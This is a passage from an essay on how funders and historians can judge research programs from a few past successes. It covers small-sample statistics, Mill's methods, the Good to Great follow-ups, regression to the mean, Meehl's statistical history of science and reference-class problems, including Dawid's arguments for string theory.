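If all five successful programs in a sample had a trait, the one-sided 95 percent lower bound on the share of successful programs with that trait is about 55 percent. The result is therefore compatible with four in ten successful programs lacking the trait. With ten out of ten, the bound is 74 percent. Dion's estimate that five successes may be enough to support a necessary condition is less strict because it compares the hypothesis that the trait is always present with one alternative at a time.

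### Adding five failures

Suppose the historian also finds five failures, two of which have the trait. Fisher's exact test is the usual way to judge such a small table. Seven of the ten programs have the trait and three lack it. If the trait is unrelated to success, the three that lack it are equally likely to be any three of the ten. There are 120 ways to choose three programs from ten, and in 10 of them all three are failures. The chance of a split this favourable is therefore 10/120, or about 0.08, which is above the conventional threshold of 0.05.

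If the historian changes the coding of just one program, the result changes a great deal:

| Successes with the trait | Failures with the trait | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5/210, or 0.02 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 10/120, or 0.08 |
| 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 10/45, or 0.22 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 55/210, or 0.26 |

It is not unusual for two coders to disagree about one program in five, which would be two of these ten. Either disagreement could determine whether the trait looks like a discovery.

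The five failures are still very useful. Of the 100 useless traits that each occur in 80 percent of programs, about 33 turned up in all five successes, but only about two of those will also turn up in no more than two of the failures. Those two look exactly like real findings. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of traits tried, which for 100 traits lowers it from 0.05 to 0.0005. Even a perfect result, with the trait in every success and no failure, has a p-value of 1/252, or about 0.004, and does not pass. A perfect result would pass with seven successes and seven failures, or with five of each if the historian had tried no more than 12 traits.

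A funder doesn't have to follow these conventions, and might reasonably let a weakly supported trait break a tie between two proposals. But it would be a mistake to turn down a better proposal because it lacks a trait supported only by a table of ten programs.

### Exemplars that influenced one another

These calculations treat every program as a separate piece of evidence, but the usual exemplars in the alignment argument are closely linked. Four of the five (probability, computability, information and utility) date from 1933 to 1948. Turing studied at Princeton for two years while von Neumann worked there, Shannon spent a year at Princeton soon afterwards, and Turing and Shannon had conversations over tea at Bell Labs in 1943.

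Hilbert's influence is even more important. Kolmogorov gave probability the kind of axioms Hilbert had asked for in 1900, Turing answered Hilbert's decision problem, and von Neumann had worked with Hilbert in Göttingen. These three may therefore count as only one case of a successful formalism starting from a few clean axioms, because Hilbert may have persuaded a generation of mathematicians to work that way. If he did, that generation's failures would start from clean axioms too.

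Survey statisticians have a formula for this problem, because people in the same village tend to give similar answers. If n cases all have correlation ρ with one another, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent cases. With five cases and a correlation of 0.5, this is 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7. Ten such cases are worth 1.8, and no number of them is ever worth more than 2. So someone who has four theories from the 1930s and 1940s should look for the next one in another century, or at least in another circle of people.

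Nobody knows the real correlation between famous formalisms, and it must differ from trait to trait. The five exemplars may be nearly independent in whether the founder worked alone but very similar in how they use axioms. The formula is useful mainly as a warning against feeling more certain after adding cases from the same place.

Similarity between cases does less harm, and can even help, when a historian pairs successes with failures, as Project SAPPHO did. For example, if both programs in a pair took a style from Hilbert, that style can't explain why only one of them worked.

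### Mill's methods and Lieberson's objection

Many historians who work with a few cases reason without calculation, using two rules that the philosopher John Stuart Mill set out in 1843. Under the method of agreement, if several cases with the same outcome have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause. Under the method of difference, if a case with the outcome and a case without it differ in only one circumstance, that circumstance is the cause. Someone who asks what Shannon, Turing and Pearl had in common is using the method of agreement.

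In *Small N's and big conclusions* (1991), the sociologist Stanley Lieberson argues that to draw a causal conclusion from a few cases with Mill's methods, a researcher must assume that causes always produce their effects, that measurements contain no errors, that the outcome has only one cause, and that causes do not interact. He thinks these assumptions are normally unrealistic for social processes. Mill himself doubted that his methods would work on political questions, for similar reasons.

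Three invented programs are enough to show the difficulty:

| Program | Simple core | Works near engineers | Generous funding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Success |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Success |
| D | Yes | No | No | Failure |

Programs A and B both succeeded and have only a simple core in common, so by the method of agreement the simple core is the cause. Program D failed, and it differs from A only in whether it worked near engineers, so by the method of difference that is the cause. The simple core can't be, because D had one too. The two methods give conflicting answers even though each has been applied correctly.

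The conflict disappears if we drop Lieberson's assumptions. Perhaps a simple theory needs either engineers or money to succeed, in which case there are two routes to success and the traits interact. Perhaps all three programs had an even chance of success and D was unlucky. With those odds, A would succeed and D would fail in a quarter of such comparisons even if working near engineers made no difference. Or perhaps the historian missed letters showing that B's founder had lunch with engineers every week, in which case the method of agreement can't separate the effect of the engineers from that of the simple core.

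In *Quality Meets Quantity*, Sekhon recommends comparing how likely the outcome is under the relevant alternatives, here with and without the trait, instead of assuming that causes always work. This is sound advice, but estimating both probabilities takes more than three programs.

### Following the evidence inside one case

The best reply to Lieberson is that a single case can supply many observations. A historian who studies one program closely can make dozens, about the order of events, who read what, and which problems people were stuck on. Political scientists call this process tracing. The researcher proposes a chain of steps by which the trait could have led to the outcome, then looks for evidence of each step.

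The evidence is mixed for the claim that Shannon succeeded because he worked near engineers. In February 1939, as a graduate student at MIT, he wrote to the engineer Vannevar Bush that he had been working on the general properties of systems for sending messages. He had spent only a summer at Bell Labs by then and did not join its permanent staff until 1941, so the project did not start there. In 1945 he finished a secret report on cryptography for Bell Labs that already contained much of the mathematics of his 1948 paper, which suggests that the wartime work mattered. He begins the 1948 paper by crediting two Bell engineers, Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley. In 1928 Hartley had measured information by the logarithm of the number of possible messages, and Shannon's measure extends this to messages that are not equally likely. But Hartley had published his paper, so Shannon could have read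 it anywhere.

This is a much better account than "he worked near engineers". The engineers contributed a published idea and a wartime problem, so a funder who wants the same effect might do as well by giving theorists a good library and a hard practical question as by moving them closer to engineers.

One document can also be strong evidence. Suppose a historian would find a letter thanking an engineer for the central idea 50 percent of the time if the engineer had supplied it, and 2 percent of the time if not. Finding the letter would multiply the odds that the engineer supplied the idea by 25. So process tracing can justify confidence about a single case, provided the historian doesn't treat a letter, a diary and a memoir by the same person as three independent pieces of evidence.

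Case studies are also useful alongside statistics. According to the Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998), scholars routinely return to a few cases to check their concepts and measurements and to refine causal claims, even when they have data on many. In its example, statistical studies first found that democracies rarely fight one another, and researchers then compared particular cases closely.

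Organizations that rarely face important events have a similar problem to historians of successful theories. An airline can't wait for many crashes to learn about safety. March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, describe how organizations learn more from a short history, including by studying near-misses and working through hypothetical histories, meaning events that could easily have happened but didn't. A near collision between two aircraft can teach people about collisions, although they can read it as proof either that the system is dangerous or that its safeguards work. March and his co-authors do not claim that these methods reliably produce valid knowledge or even agreement.

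When several people make the same discovery independently, we can judge fairly well what would have happened without one of them. If Turing had fallen ill in 1935, Church would still have settled Hilbert's decision problem in 1936, because he did so independently. The American logician Emil Post also described something very like Turing's machine that year. So the result didn't depend on traits peculiar to Turing, though its acceptance may have, since Kurt Gödel, the leading logician of the time, was persuaded by Turing's definition of computability but not by Church's.

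Defenders of comparative history often add that they aim to explain particular outcomes, not estimate average effects. That is a fair answer to Lieberson, but average effects are usually what a funder wants to know. Process tracing can show how a trait worked in Shannon's case but not how often it works, because a hundred other theorists may also have read Hartley, taken on a wartime problem and produced nothing anyone remembers.

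### "Good to Great"

Business writers have produced the best-known trait lists, and later researchers could test some of them because share prices are public. For *Good to Great*, the management writer Jim Collins searched 1,435 established companies for ones whose results had gone from ordinary to excellent. He required a company's shares to return at least three times as much as the market over the 15 years after its turning point, and the change could not simply reflect a boom in its industry. Eleven companies passed, including Walgreens, Gillette, Wells Fargo and the electronics retailer Circuit City. The eleven returned an average of 6.9 times as much as the market.

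Collins paired each of the 11 winners with a similar company that had the same opportunities but did not match their success. His team conducted 84 interviews and studied 980 combined years of financial data. He concluded that the winners chose the right people before choosing a direction, faced unpleasant facts, settled on one simple idea of what they could do best, and worked steadily instead of launching dramatic programs of change. He was convinced that this applied to people in any kind of work.

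If people who did not know the outcomes had found a trait in all 11 winners and none of the 11 comparison companies, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of 1 in 705,432. Chance would be an unlikely explanation, even after a search through thousands of traits. But Collins's team knew which companies had won, and it is easy to describe a steady policy as stubbornness when it fails.

The choice of winners is also open to doubt, because luck alone could have produced a list like Collins's. Suppose companies' returns differ from the market's only by luck, with a standard deviation of 30 percent a year. About 6 percent of companies, or about 90 out of 1,435, would still return three times as much as the market over a given 15 years. Collins's other conditions would cut that number considerably, but he could also choose when each company's 15 years began, which would raise it. This calculation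 does not show that the 11 companies he chose were merely lucky.

Two papers in the November 2008 issue of *Academy of Management Perspectives* followed the companies further. Bruce Resnick and Timothy Smunt found that only one of the 11 still had superior share performance by Collins's own measure, and that none did after adjustment for risk. According to Wake Forest University's *Babcock professors scrutinize methodology in best-selling business book*, they also objected that Collins had picked the starting months after looking at the data, had not tested whether greatness lasted, had not allowed for risk, and had not checked whether the differences were statistically significant.

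Bruce Niendorf and Kristine Beck ranked the 11 companies alongside the 2006 Fortune 500 and found that their average position was 202nd. They also found that the companies' long-term share returns did not differ significantly from those of the average company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The returns are more relevant because Collins had chosen the companies by their returns. Klein (2008), a blog post by an economist who dislikes such books, quotes both results. The University of Wisconsin Oshkosh, where Niendorf and Beck taught, added in its notice about the paper that Circuit City, one of the 11, had recently filed for bankruptcy. Niendorf and Beck concluded, in a passage that Miller (2016) quotes, that Collins had shown that the 11 companies shared these principles during the years he studied, but not that adopting them would lead another company to better than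 average results.

These follow-ups are strong evidence against the claim of lasting greatness but much weaker evidence against the principles. With the same assumed variation of 30 percent a year, the average of 11 companies over five years has a standard error of about 4 percentage points a year, so researchers would usually miss an advantage smaller than about 8 points. The companies had returned 6.9 times as much as the market over 15 years, beating it by roughly 14 percent a year, and a test would very probably have detected that advantage if it had continued. An advantage of 2 percent a year would be well worth having, but a study of 11 companies could not have detected it.

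A reader of Klein's post objected that the companies may have stopped following the principles. Klein replied that Collins had chosen the companies by their financial results, not their practices, and that the new studies repeated his approach for a later period. If the practices had changed, the later results are weak evidence of whether the practices work. But Collins had inferred that they work from good results in one period, so poor results in the next remove much of his reason for thinking so.

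A list of traits can be sensible advice even if the study behind it provides no evidence for it. Smunt had used the book to organize strategy discussions at his business school and thought it had helped. Resnick also thought highly of Collins's ideas, but doubted that anyone could reach them by analysing financial data.

### Regression to the mean

Part of the decline was predictable without knowing anything about the companies. Any result depends partly on things that last, such as skill, and partly on luck. If someone picks the best performers out of a large group, most of them will have had both. The skill will still be there in the next period, but the luck will on average be ordinary, so their results will fall back towards the average of the group. This is regression to the mean. If results in two periods have the same spread and a correlation r, then

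expected later result = average + r × (earlier result − average).

For example, if the average company earns 12 percent on its capital, and the correlation between past and later returns is 0.4, then companies that have been earning 20 percent should later earn an average of 12 + 0.4 × 8, or about 15 percent. Nothing has to go wrong for this to happen. By the same reasoning, the worst performers will on average improve.

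In 1982 Thomas Peters and Robert Waterman published the bestseller *In Search of Excellence*, in which they derived eight attributes, such as a bias toward action and staying close to customers, from companies with outstanding financial records. In an article with the same title, the investment manager Michelle Clayman (1987) compared the performance of 29 of these companies in 1976–80 with their performance in 1981–85. Their average return on equity fell from 19.1 to 12.9 percent, and their average growth in assets fell from 21.8 to 10.7 percent a year. Eighteen of the 29 had lower share returns than the S&P 500, but the group as a whole still beat the index by about 1 percent a year because a few companies, above all Wal-Mart, did extremely well.

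Clayman then picked 39 companies that had been in the bottom third on all six of her financial measures. Over the next five years, 25 of them beat the index, and the group beat it by more than 12 percent a year.

That comparison must have made the 39 look better than they were, because Clayman chose them from companies still in the S&P 500 when she did the study, which left out any that had collapsed or shrunk out of the index. The 39 also didn't become much better businesses. Return on capital fell in 20 of them, while the price investors would pay relative to book value rose in 36. Regression to the mean is easier to see by comparing the two groups. Return on capital fell in 83 percent of the excellent companies but in only 51 percent of the others, so the difficult economy of the early 1980s can't fully explain the excellent companies' decline.

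Laboratories and research styles should regress toward the mean in the same way. Whichever institute produced the most famous theories of the last 20 years owes some of that success to luck, so it will probably do less well in the next 20, and a funder who copies its methods probably won't match its past record either.

Associations between traits and success also regress toward the mean. If a historian tries many traits and keeps the one most strongly associated with success, that association will usually be weaker in new cases, because chance probably strengthened it in the original ones. This effect has been measured in finance. In 2016 R. David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff re-examined 97 company characteristics that researchers had reported as predictors of share returns. Portfolios based on these characteristics earned 26 percent less in the years just after the original data ended than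 they had during the original period, and 58 percent less after the research was published. Some of the later fall came from investors acting on the research, but the earlier fall gives an idea of how much of an effect can be due to chance in the sample, even with decades of data on thousands of companies.

### Meehl's random sample of theories

The psychologist Paul Meehl thought that historians and philosophers should stop trying to settle these questions with a few cases. He was well known for showing that simple formulas often predict patients' behaviour at least as well as experienced clinicians do, and in *Cliometric Metatheory* (1992) he proposed a similar approach to the history of science. He argued that the relation between a scientist's methods and the result is probabilistic, so researchers should draw a random sample of episodes from the history of science and analyse them statistically.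 He expected that relying on case studies alone would lead to the kind of endless disagreement he had seen among psychotherapists.

Meehl and his fellow psychologist David Faust later gave a simple reason why case studies can't settle such disputes. In *Using Meta-Scientific Studies to Clarify or Resolve Questions* (2002), they imagine a table that sorts episodes by whether the method was good or bad and whether the outcome was good or bad. Science is so large that anyone could fill all four cells with examples, even if good methods succeed much more often. Across tens of thousands of episodes, a method that works 1 percent of the time will have hundreds of successes. A poor method that many people use can even have more total successes than a better one that few use.

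They also doubt that anyone can weigh many traits at once by judgment. Theories can be simple, rigorous, broad, elegant or good at predicting surprising numbers, and a theory that is strong in one respect is often weak in another. Meehl compared the usual practice to looking at a full shopping trolley and guessing the bill instead of letting the clerk add it up.

Faust and Meehl's plan for evaluating grants is the version closest to a funder's problem. Researchers would list as many features as possible that experienced reviewers believe matter. They would take old proposals whose results are known, have several judges rate each proposal on every feature, and check that the judges agree. Then they would use regression, a statistical method for separating the contributions of several variables, to find which features predicted success and which were redundant. As an example of a possible finding,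 Faust and Meehl suggest that a researcher's past success might predict a project's results far better than the institution's name or a thorough literature review.

The number of programs such a study needs depends on the success rate and how much the trait raises it. Faust and Meehl thought the number might be smaller than people suppose. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a trait that raises the success rate from 20 to 50 percent, a historian needs about 36 programs with the trait and 36 without. If the trait raises the rate from 2 to 5 percent, which may be more typical of ambitious theory, the historian needs nearly 600 of each. Sampling equal numbers of successes and failures can reduce the number needed. About 90 of each would be enough to detect a trait found in 70 percent of successes and 50 percent of failures.

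Hardly anyone has tried it. In 1992 Meehl believed that he and Faust were the only scholars who had clearly argued for a strong form of the idea, although a few others were applying statistics to related questions, such as which scientists are quick to accept correct new theories. In *Why Paul Meehl will revolutionize the philosophy of science* (2005), Faust still described it as one of Meehl's less widely known contributions. The follow-up of 101 promising medical discoveries is similar in some ways, but it covered one kind of discovery over a short period.

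One professional obstacle is that historians build careers on knowing a few episodes deeply, and few would want to spend years rating forgotten theories on a seven-point scale. The idea can also seem to threaten philosophers' work. When Faust was a graduate student, his supervisor sent him to explain it to the head of the philosophy department, who answered that if Faust was right, "my life work has been a waste". Faust and Meehl disagreed and thought their results would give philosophers more to do.

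The method also has problems. Nobody has a complete list of past theories from which to draw a random sample. Judges have to agree on what counts as success, but when Meehl asked a group of psychologists how much weight to give different aspects of a theory's closeness to the truth, they disagreed. He was somewhat reassured that changing the weights made little difference to the total score. A more serious problem is that survival depends partly on taste. If scientists prefer simple theories, those theories will get more attention and last longer whether or not they are closer to the truth, and simplicity would appear to predict success in a statistical study of survival.

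A funder could reduce this last problem by choosing an outcome that doesn't depend on what theorists admire, such as whether engineers outside the field used the result. The work is feasible. If two people each spent three days coding each of 180 programs, it would take 1,080 working days, or roughly five years of one person's time.

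## Choosing the reference class for a present program

A historian who tests traits carefully may find one that correlates with success. To apply it to a present program, a funder still needs a base rate, which is the success rate of some class of past programs. That class is the present program's reference class, and someone has to choose it.

Every program belongs to many classes. A mathematical theory of agency, for example, is a formal theory, a piece of computer science, a project that donors pay for, and an attempt to prevent a disaster. Each class has its own success rate, and the rates alone don't determine which one to use. The English logician John Venn described this problem in the nineteenth century, and philosophers usually treated it as a flaw in one theory of probability, which holds that probabilities are frequencies. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek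 (2007) argues that every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions has some version of the problem. He proposes to treat all probability as conditional. A program then has one chance of success given that it is a formal theory, another given that donors pay for it, and so on, but no unconditional chance. This removes the question of which number is the true one, but Hájek concedes that people who have to act still need to know which number to rely on.

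### How much the class can matter

Suppose that a trait has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it is twice as common among successes as among failures. Its effect depends on the base rate:

| Base rate | Prior odds | Odds with the trait | Chance of success with the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2.0% |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| 30% | 3 to 7 | 6 to 7 | 46% |

The trait at most doubles the chance of success, while moving from the lowest base rate to the highest multiplies it by 23. A program in the 1 percent class would need a trait with a likelihood ratio of about 42 to reach 30 percent, the chance of an average program in the best class. So two people who agree about the trait can still disagree about whether to fund the program if they choose different reference classes.

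A trait's likelihood ratio also depends on the class. All formal programs use mathematics, so among them using mathematics has a likelihood ratio of 1, though it might be informative in a class that includes experimental work. It is also easy to count a trait twice. In the invented example of 100 attempts to formalize a concept, 13 percent of those with a simple core succeeded, compared with 10 percent overall. Someone who takes "attempts with a simple core" as the class has already used the trait, so also applying its likelihood ratio of 1.35 would wrongly raise the estimate from 13 to 17 percent.

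### Candidate classes for a theory of agency

People who argue from past successes usually compare a theory of agency with formalisms that are now in textbooks. These are all survivors, so the class has no useful base rate. It does have some information about how long success takes:

| Formalism | Early serious work | Accepted form | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computability | Hilbert's decision problem, 1928 | 1936 | 8 |
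| Information | Hartley's measure, 1928 | 1948 | 20 |
| Causal models | Wright's path analysis, 1921 | About 1990 | About 70 |
| Utility | Daniel Bernoulli on gambles, 1738 | 1940s | About 200 |
| Probability | Pascal and Fermat's letters, 1654 | 1933 | 279 |

The starting dates are debatable. Few people looked for axioms of probability between 1654 and 1900, and counting from 1900, when Hilbert asked for them, gives 33 years instead of 279. Even so, only computability clearly took less than 20 years, and alignment researchers may have less time than that.

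A better class is all the formal programs that people proposed in one field and period. In the 1970s and 1980s, for example, AI researchers were choosing between several formalisms for reasoning with uncertain information:

- Certainty factors attached a number to each rule in a medical program called MYCIN.
- Fuzzy logic let statements be partly true.
- Dempster–Shafer theory spread belief over sets of possibilities.
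- Default logic and circumscription were two ways to draw conclusions that hold unless something contradicts them.
- Bayesian networks used ordinary probability.

Bayesian networks did best. Engineers also use fuzzy logic to control appliances and Dempster–Shafer theory to combine readings from several sensors, so the success rate is one in six if success means doing best, or three in six if it means being used. Both figures are probably too high, because these are the six that people remember. Researchers have held regular meetings on uncertainty in AI since 1985, and the failures can be counted from the surviving proceedings.

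This class resembles alignment in its subject but differs in other ways. Researchers could build an expert system, compare its advice with a doctor's, and try again as often as they liked. The patients were also not adversaries looking for flaws in the formalism. But the class does include a case where the object of study changed. Certainty factors suited expert systems made of hand-written rules and largely disappeared along with them. A theory of agency could disappear the same way if it fits one kind of AI system and engineers switch to another.

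Someone worried about systems that don't exist yet might choose a reference class of theories developed before the technology they described. Turing described a universal computing machine before anyone had built an electronic one. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published his rocket equation in 1903, 23 years before the first liquid-fuelled rocket flew. But this class also includes failures. Nineteenth-century writers on flight used a rule, based on Newton's mechanics, that made wings look nearly useless. Under this rule, the force of air on a tilted plate is proportional to the square of the sine of the angle, so halving a small angle would cut the force to a quarter. In fact, it roughly halves the force.

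Nobody can count this class properly, because if a technology never arrives, its theory is never tested and people soon forget it. In 1992 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published a detailed analysis of machines that would assemble products atom by atom. No one has built them, so his theory is neither a success nor a failure. Builders of rockets and aircraft could also crash many times while they corrected their theories, but people working on highly capable AI may not have that chance.

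The class most like a theory of agency is alignment agendas so far, and it is also the least informative. Of the 15 formal agendas in the 2024 survey, anywhere from none to 12 ended within a year, and none has reached its main goal. Even if all 15 had clearly failed, the record would be compatible at the 95 percent level with any success rate up to

1 − 0.05^(1/15) = 18 percent.

Since most of them are unresolved, they rule out even less than that.

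Cryptography has much more to do with strong optimization, the condition that matters most for a True Name, than these other classes do. In 2017 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology accepted 69 proposals for encryption and digital signatures designed to resist quantum computers, and invited everyone to attack them. It chose four in July 2022. Weeks later, two mathematicians broke SIKE, another candidate that had survived years of scrutiny, in about an hour on one processor core. This is an unusually good class because the agency fixed its list before the outcomes were known and skilled opponents tested the entries. The agency chose only about 6 percent of the proposals, but it needed only a few winners, and some of those it passed over are still unbroken. Cryptographers also start with an exact definition of what an attacker must not be able to do. A theory of agency would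 have to supply that definition, so its base rate may well be lower.

### Dawid's argument for string theory

The philosopher Richard Dawid has worked out the most detailed argument from a reference class to a particular research program. String theory is the proposal that the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings, and that this accounts for gravity as well as the other forces. Its distinctive effects should appear only at energies far beyond any accelerator. Many physicists have nonetheless trusted it for decades, and Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, gives three arguments that could justify some of that trust:

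- No alternatives: scientists have looked hard and long for another solution to the same problem and have not found one.
- Success in the field: earlier theories in the field that met certain conditions tended to succeed when tested, and the new theory meets those conditions too. Dawid calls this the meta-inductive argument.
- Unexpected explanations: the theory turns out to explain things that nobody built it to explain.

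Dawid uses "success" to mean viability. A theory is viable up to some energy, for instance, if it agrees with all the data that anyone could collect up to that energy. He uses "confirmation" to mean any rise, however small, in the probability that a theory is viable. He does not claim that such arguments could replace experiments, and he says they have never conclusively confirmed a theory in any science.

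Dawid refuses to count elegance, beauty or simplicity as confirmation, because people can't measure these qualities well and inferring success from them assumes an untested link. He is nearly as doubtful about mathematical fertility, a theory's tendency to produce new mathematics. Fertility would count only if there were a hypothesis that predicts it and is also correlated with success. The obvious candidate is that the world is complex, so a theory that describes it produces rich mathematics. But a theory of a world more complex than ours might produce even richer mathematics. Requiring such a hypothesis is a good test for any proposed trait, and many of the traits people admire in famous formalisms would have trouble passing it.

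Dawid connects his own arguments by proposing that few possible theories fit what scientists already know. If so, scientists will probably fail to find alternatives, their theories will often succeed, and each theory will have to solve several problems. This hypothesis also makes it more likely that the theory they have is right.

Each of the three arguments is weak alone. Scientists may have found no alternatives because they were not clever enough. A field's record of success doesn't support a new theory unless that theory resembles the earlier ones in relevant ways. A theory may explain something unexpected because the problems themselves are linked, and a rival theory could use the same link. Dawid thinks the arguments make up for one another's weaknesses. Repeated success is hard to explain if the scientists are incompetent, so it supports the claim that alternatives are scarce. And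 because the new theory has no known rivals, its reference class should consist of earlier theories that also had none.

### The mathematics of having no alternatives

Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that a failed search for rivals can raise a theory's probability. Let T be the claim that the theory agrees with all past and future observations, and F the fact that scientists have found no alternative. Let Y be the unknown number of alternatives, and D the difficulty of finding one. The proof assumes that:

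1. once someone knows Y, learning F makes no further difference to the probability of T;
2. D and Y are independent;
3. more alternatives never make F more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely;
4. more alternatives never make T more likely;
5. the number of alternatives is uncertain, and at least two possible values make a real difference to both F and T.

Write yₖ for the probability of k alternatives, dⱼ for the probability of difficulty j, tₖ for the probability of T given k alternatives, and fₖⱼ for the probability of F given both. Then

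P(T and F) − P(T)P(F) = ½ Σ dⱼ yᵢ yₖ (tᵢ − tₖ)(fᵢⱼ − fₖⱼ),

with the sum over all i, j and k. Whenever i is smaller than k, neither bracket is negative, and whenever i is larger, neither is positive. So no product is below zero, and assumption 5 makes at least one of them positive. F therefore raises the probability of T. Dawid and his co-authors extend the result to people who think there may be infinitely many alternatives, provided they aren't certain of it.

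When physicists search for alternatives to a theory and find none, the theory is more likely to be right, but the problem is also more likely to be hard. Suppose they start with a 20 percent chance that there are no alternatives and an 80 percent chance that there are nine. The theory is right if there are none and has a 1 in 10 chance of being right if there are nine, so its chance before the search is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 28 percent. Suppose also that the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and that physicists would miss all nine alternatives 10 percent of the time on an easy problem and 90 percent of the time on a hard one. After a failed search, the theory's chance of being right rises from 28 to 40 percent, while the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50 to 77 percent, a slightly larger proportional increase. Dawid and colleagues recognize that the problem's difficulty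 could explain the failed search, and say that nobody can show in general that the failure supports the theory more than it supports this rival explanation.

Their remedy is to base the starting probabilities on similar theories that have already been tested, a method called empirical Bayes. If the success of earlier theories in the field justified starting with a 70 percent chance of no alternatives, the theory in the example would begin at 73 percent and reach 84 percent after the failed search. The choice of reference class adds 45 points and the search only 11, yet Dawid and colleagues leave that choice informal.

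### Disputes about string theory's reference class

Some critics object to the proof itself. Van Basshuysen (2015), in *Dawid et al.’s [2015] no alternatives argument*, argues that it begs the question, because it can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept confirmation without empirical evidence. Herzberg (2014), in *A note on "The no alternatives argument"*, notes that the proof relies on the assumption that the number of alternatives is independent of the problem's complexity, and proves a more general theorem. Tushar Menon argued that the search for alternatives matters much only if someone adjusts the starting probabilities implausibly. Dawid answers in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities required are plausible in a successful research field. His answer may be right, but it assumes that string theory belongs with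 the successes of its field, which string theory's critics deny.

*String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics* (2021) makes this objection, finding it awkward to treat general relativity and the Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, as precedents for string theory. The histories of both theories support this objection. In 1915 Einstein's theory already accounted for the extra turning of Mercury's orbit, and astronomers tested its prediction about starlight four years later. Physicists developed the Standard Model while accelerators steadily produced new results. Neither theory went decades without a test, so neither shows how often theories succeed after such a wait.

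The Higgs mechanism is a better precedent. Physicists proposed it in 1964 to explain how some particles have mass, came to trust it strongly because they could find no alternative, and discovered the predicted particle in 2012. But Dawid and colleagues note that physicists trusted the general principle without having particular confidence in any specific version. The mechanism was also part of a theory that had passed many other tests.

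The physicist Carlo Rovelli, in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016), objects that string theory does have rivals, and that any theory has "no alternatives" if the assumptions are narrow enough. The same is true of formalisms. If someone requires a theory of agency to be about maximizing utility, few alternatives will remain, whether or not agents maximize utility. The physicist Daniele Oriti remarks in *No alternative to proliferation* (2017) that cautious scientists usually claim only that a theory is the best of those available. That is a much weaker claim than having no alternatives, because the best available theory may still be poor.

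Dawid accepts part of this. He calls string theory's place in the class "particularly tricky", because the theory is so much harder than its predecessors that physicists may be worse at judging whether it has alternatives. He responds by pointing to the theory's unexpected explanations, such as its help in explaining the entropy of some black holes. He thinks such successes show that physicists understand the subject well enough for the comparison to be fair. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (2020), he adds that his approach is a reason to pursue alternative programs, not to suppress them. This follows from his premises, since a failed search for rivals is good evidence only if people really searched.

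*Cosmological Inflation and Meta-Empirical Theory Assessment* (2023) reports that views of string theory diverge widely and that Dawid and most string theorists are still convinced it has a uniquely strong claim to having no alternatives. The critics have the better case on the reference class. String theory's unexpected explanations are evidence that it is more than a guess, but we can't use them to estimate how often theories succeed when nobody could test them for 40 years.

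### Sweeping arguments and missing base rates

Philosophers have argued similarly about science as a whole. According to the no-miracles argument, today's best theories predict so well that it would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. According to the pessimistic induction, many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, reject both arguments for leaving out a base rate.

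They compare the no-miracles argument to a medical test. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 has a disease, that the test detects every case, and that 5 percent of healthy people also test positive. Of 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 percent chance of having the disease, not 95 percent. Similarly, if true theories are rare enough, most successful theories could be false even if success is a good sign of truth.

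Repairing the argument requires knowing what share of candidate theories are true. Magnus and Callender say that nobody can count the candidates or even sample them fairly. Counting only the theories that scientists accepted doesn't help, because scientists accepted them largely for being successful. The pessimistic induction has a related fault. Larry Laudan guessed that for every successful past theory we still believe, there were half a dozen we no longer do. Even if he was right, present theories may come from a better population than past ones, and Magnus and Callender see no neutral way to find out.

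Philosophers have resisted this conclusion. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) replies that the argument was only ever about well-established theories, a small and select group. Narrowing the class is sensible, but we still need to know the rate of true theories within it. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the base rate matters in this way only if someone draws theories at random from a population, which nobody does. Dyck (2023), in *On No-Miracles and the Base-Rate Fallacy*, rejects another defence, by Psillos, and doubts that any purely probabilistic version of the argument will work.

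Henderson's point is useful to funders because the proposals they receive aren't a random sample of ideas either. Applicants have already dropped their worst ideas, and colleagues have talked them out of others. A base rate drawn from everything ever tried is therefore probably too low for a program that has passed these filters, though nobody knows by how much.

Magnus and Callender recommend retail arguments, which concern one thing at a time. Physicists came to believe in atoms because of particular experiments on the jiggling of small particles in water, not because most theories about atoms turn out to be true. A retail argument can still use base rates if scientists can measure them independently. When physicists discovered the W particle, for example, they used separately tested theories to estimate how often other processes would produce similar signals. "Formal work has succeeded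 before, so this formal program will" is a wholesale argument, so it needs an independently measured success rate for formal work. A detailed case that a particular theorem covers a particular danger does not need a success rate for all of mathematics.

### Loose appeals to the "outside view"

Psychologists use the term "outside view" for a prediction based on the results of similar cases instead of the details of the case itself. In the 1970s Daniel Kahneman and some colleagues who were writing a school curriculum expected to finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that around 40 percent of comparable teams had never finished, and that the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team took eight years. The comparison worked because someone on the team knew of several others that had attempted nearly the same task, including ones that failed.

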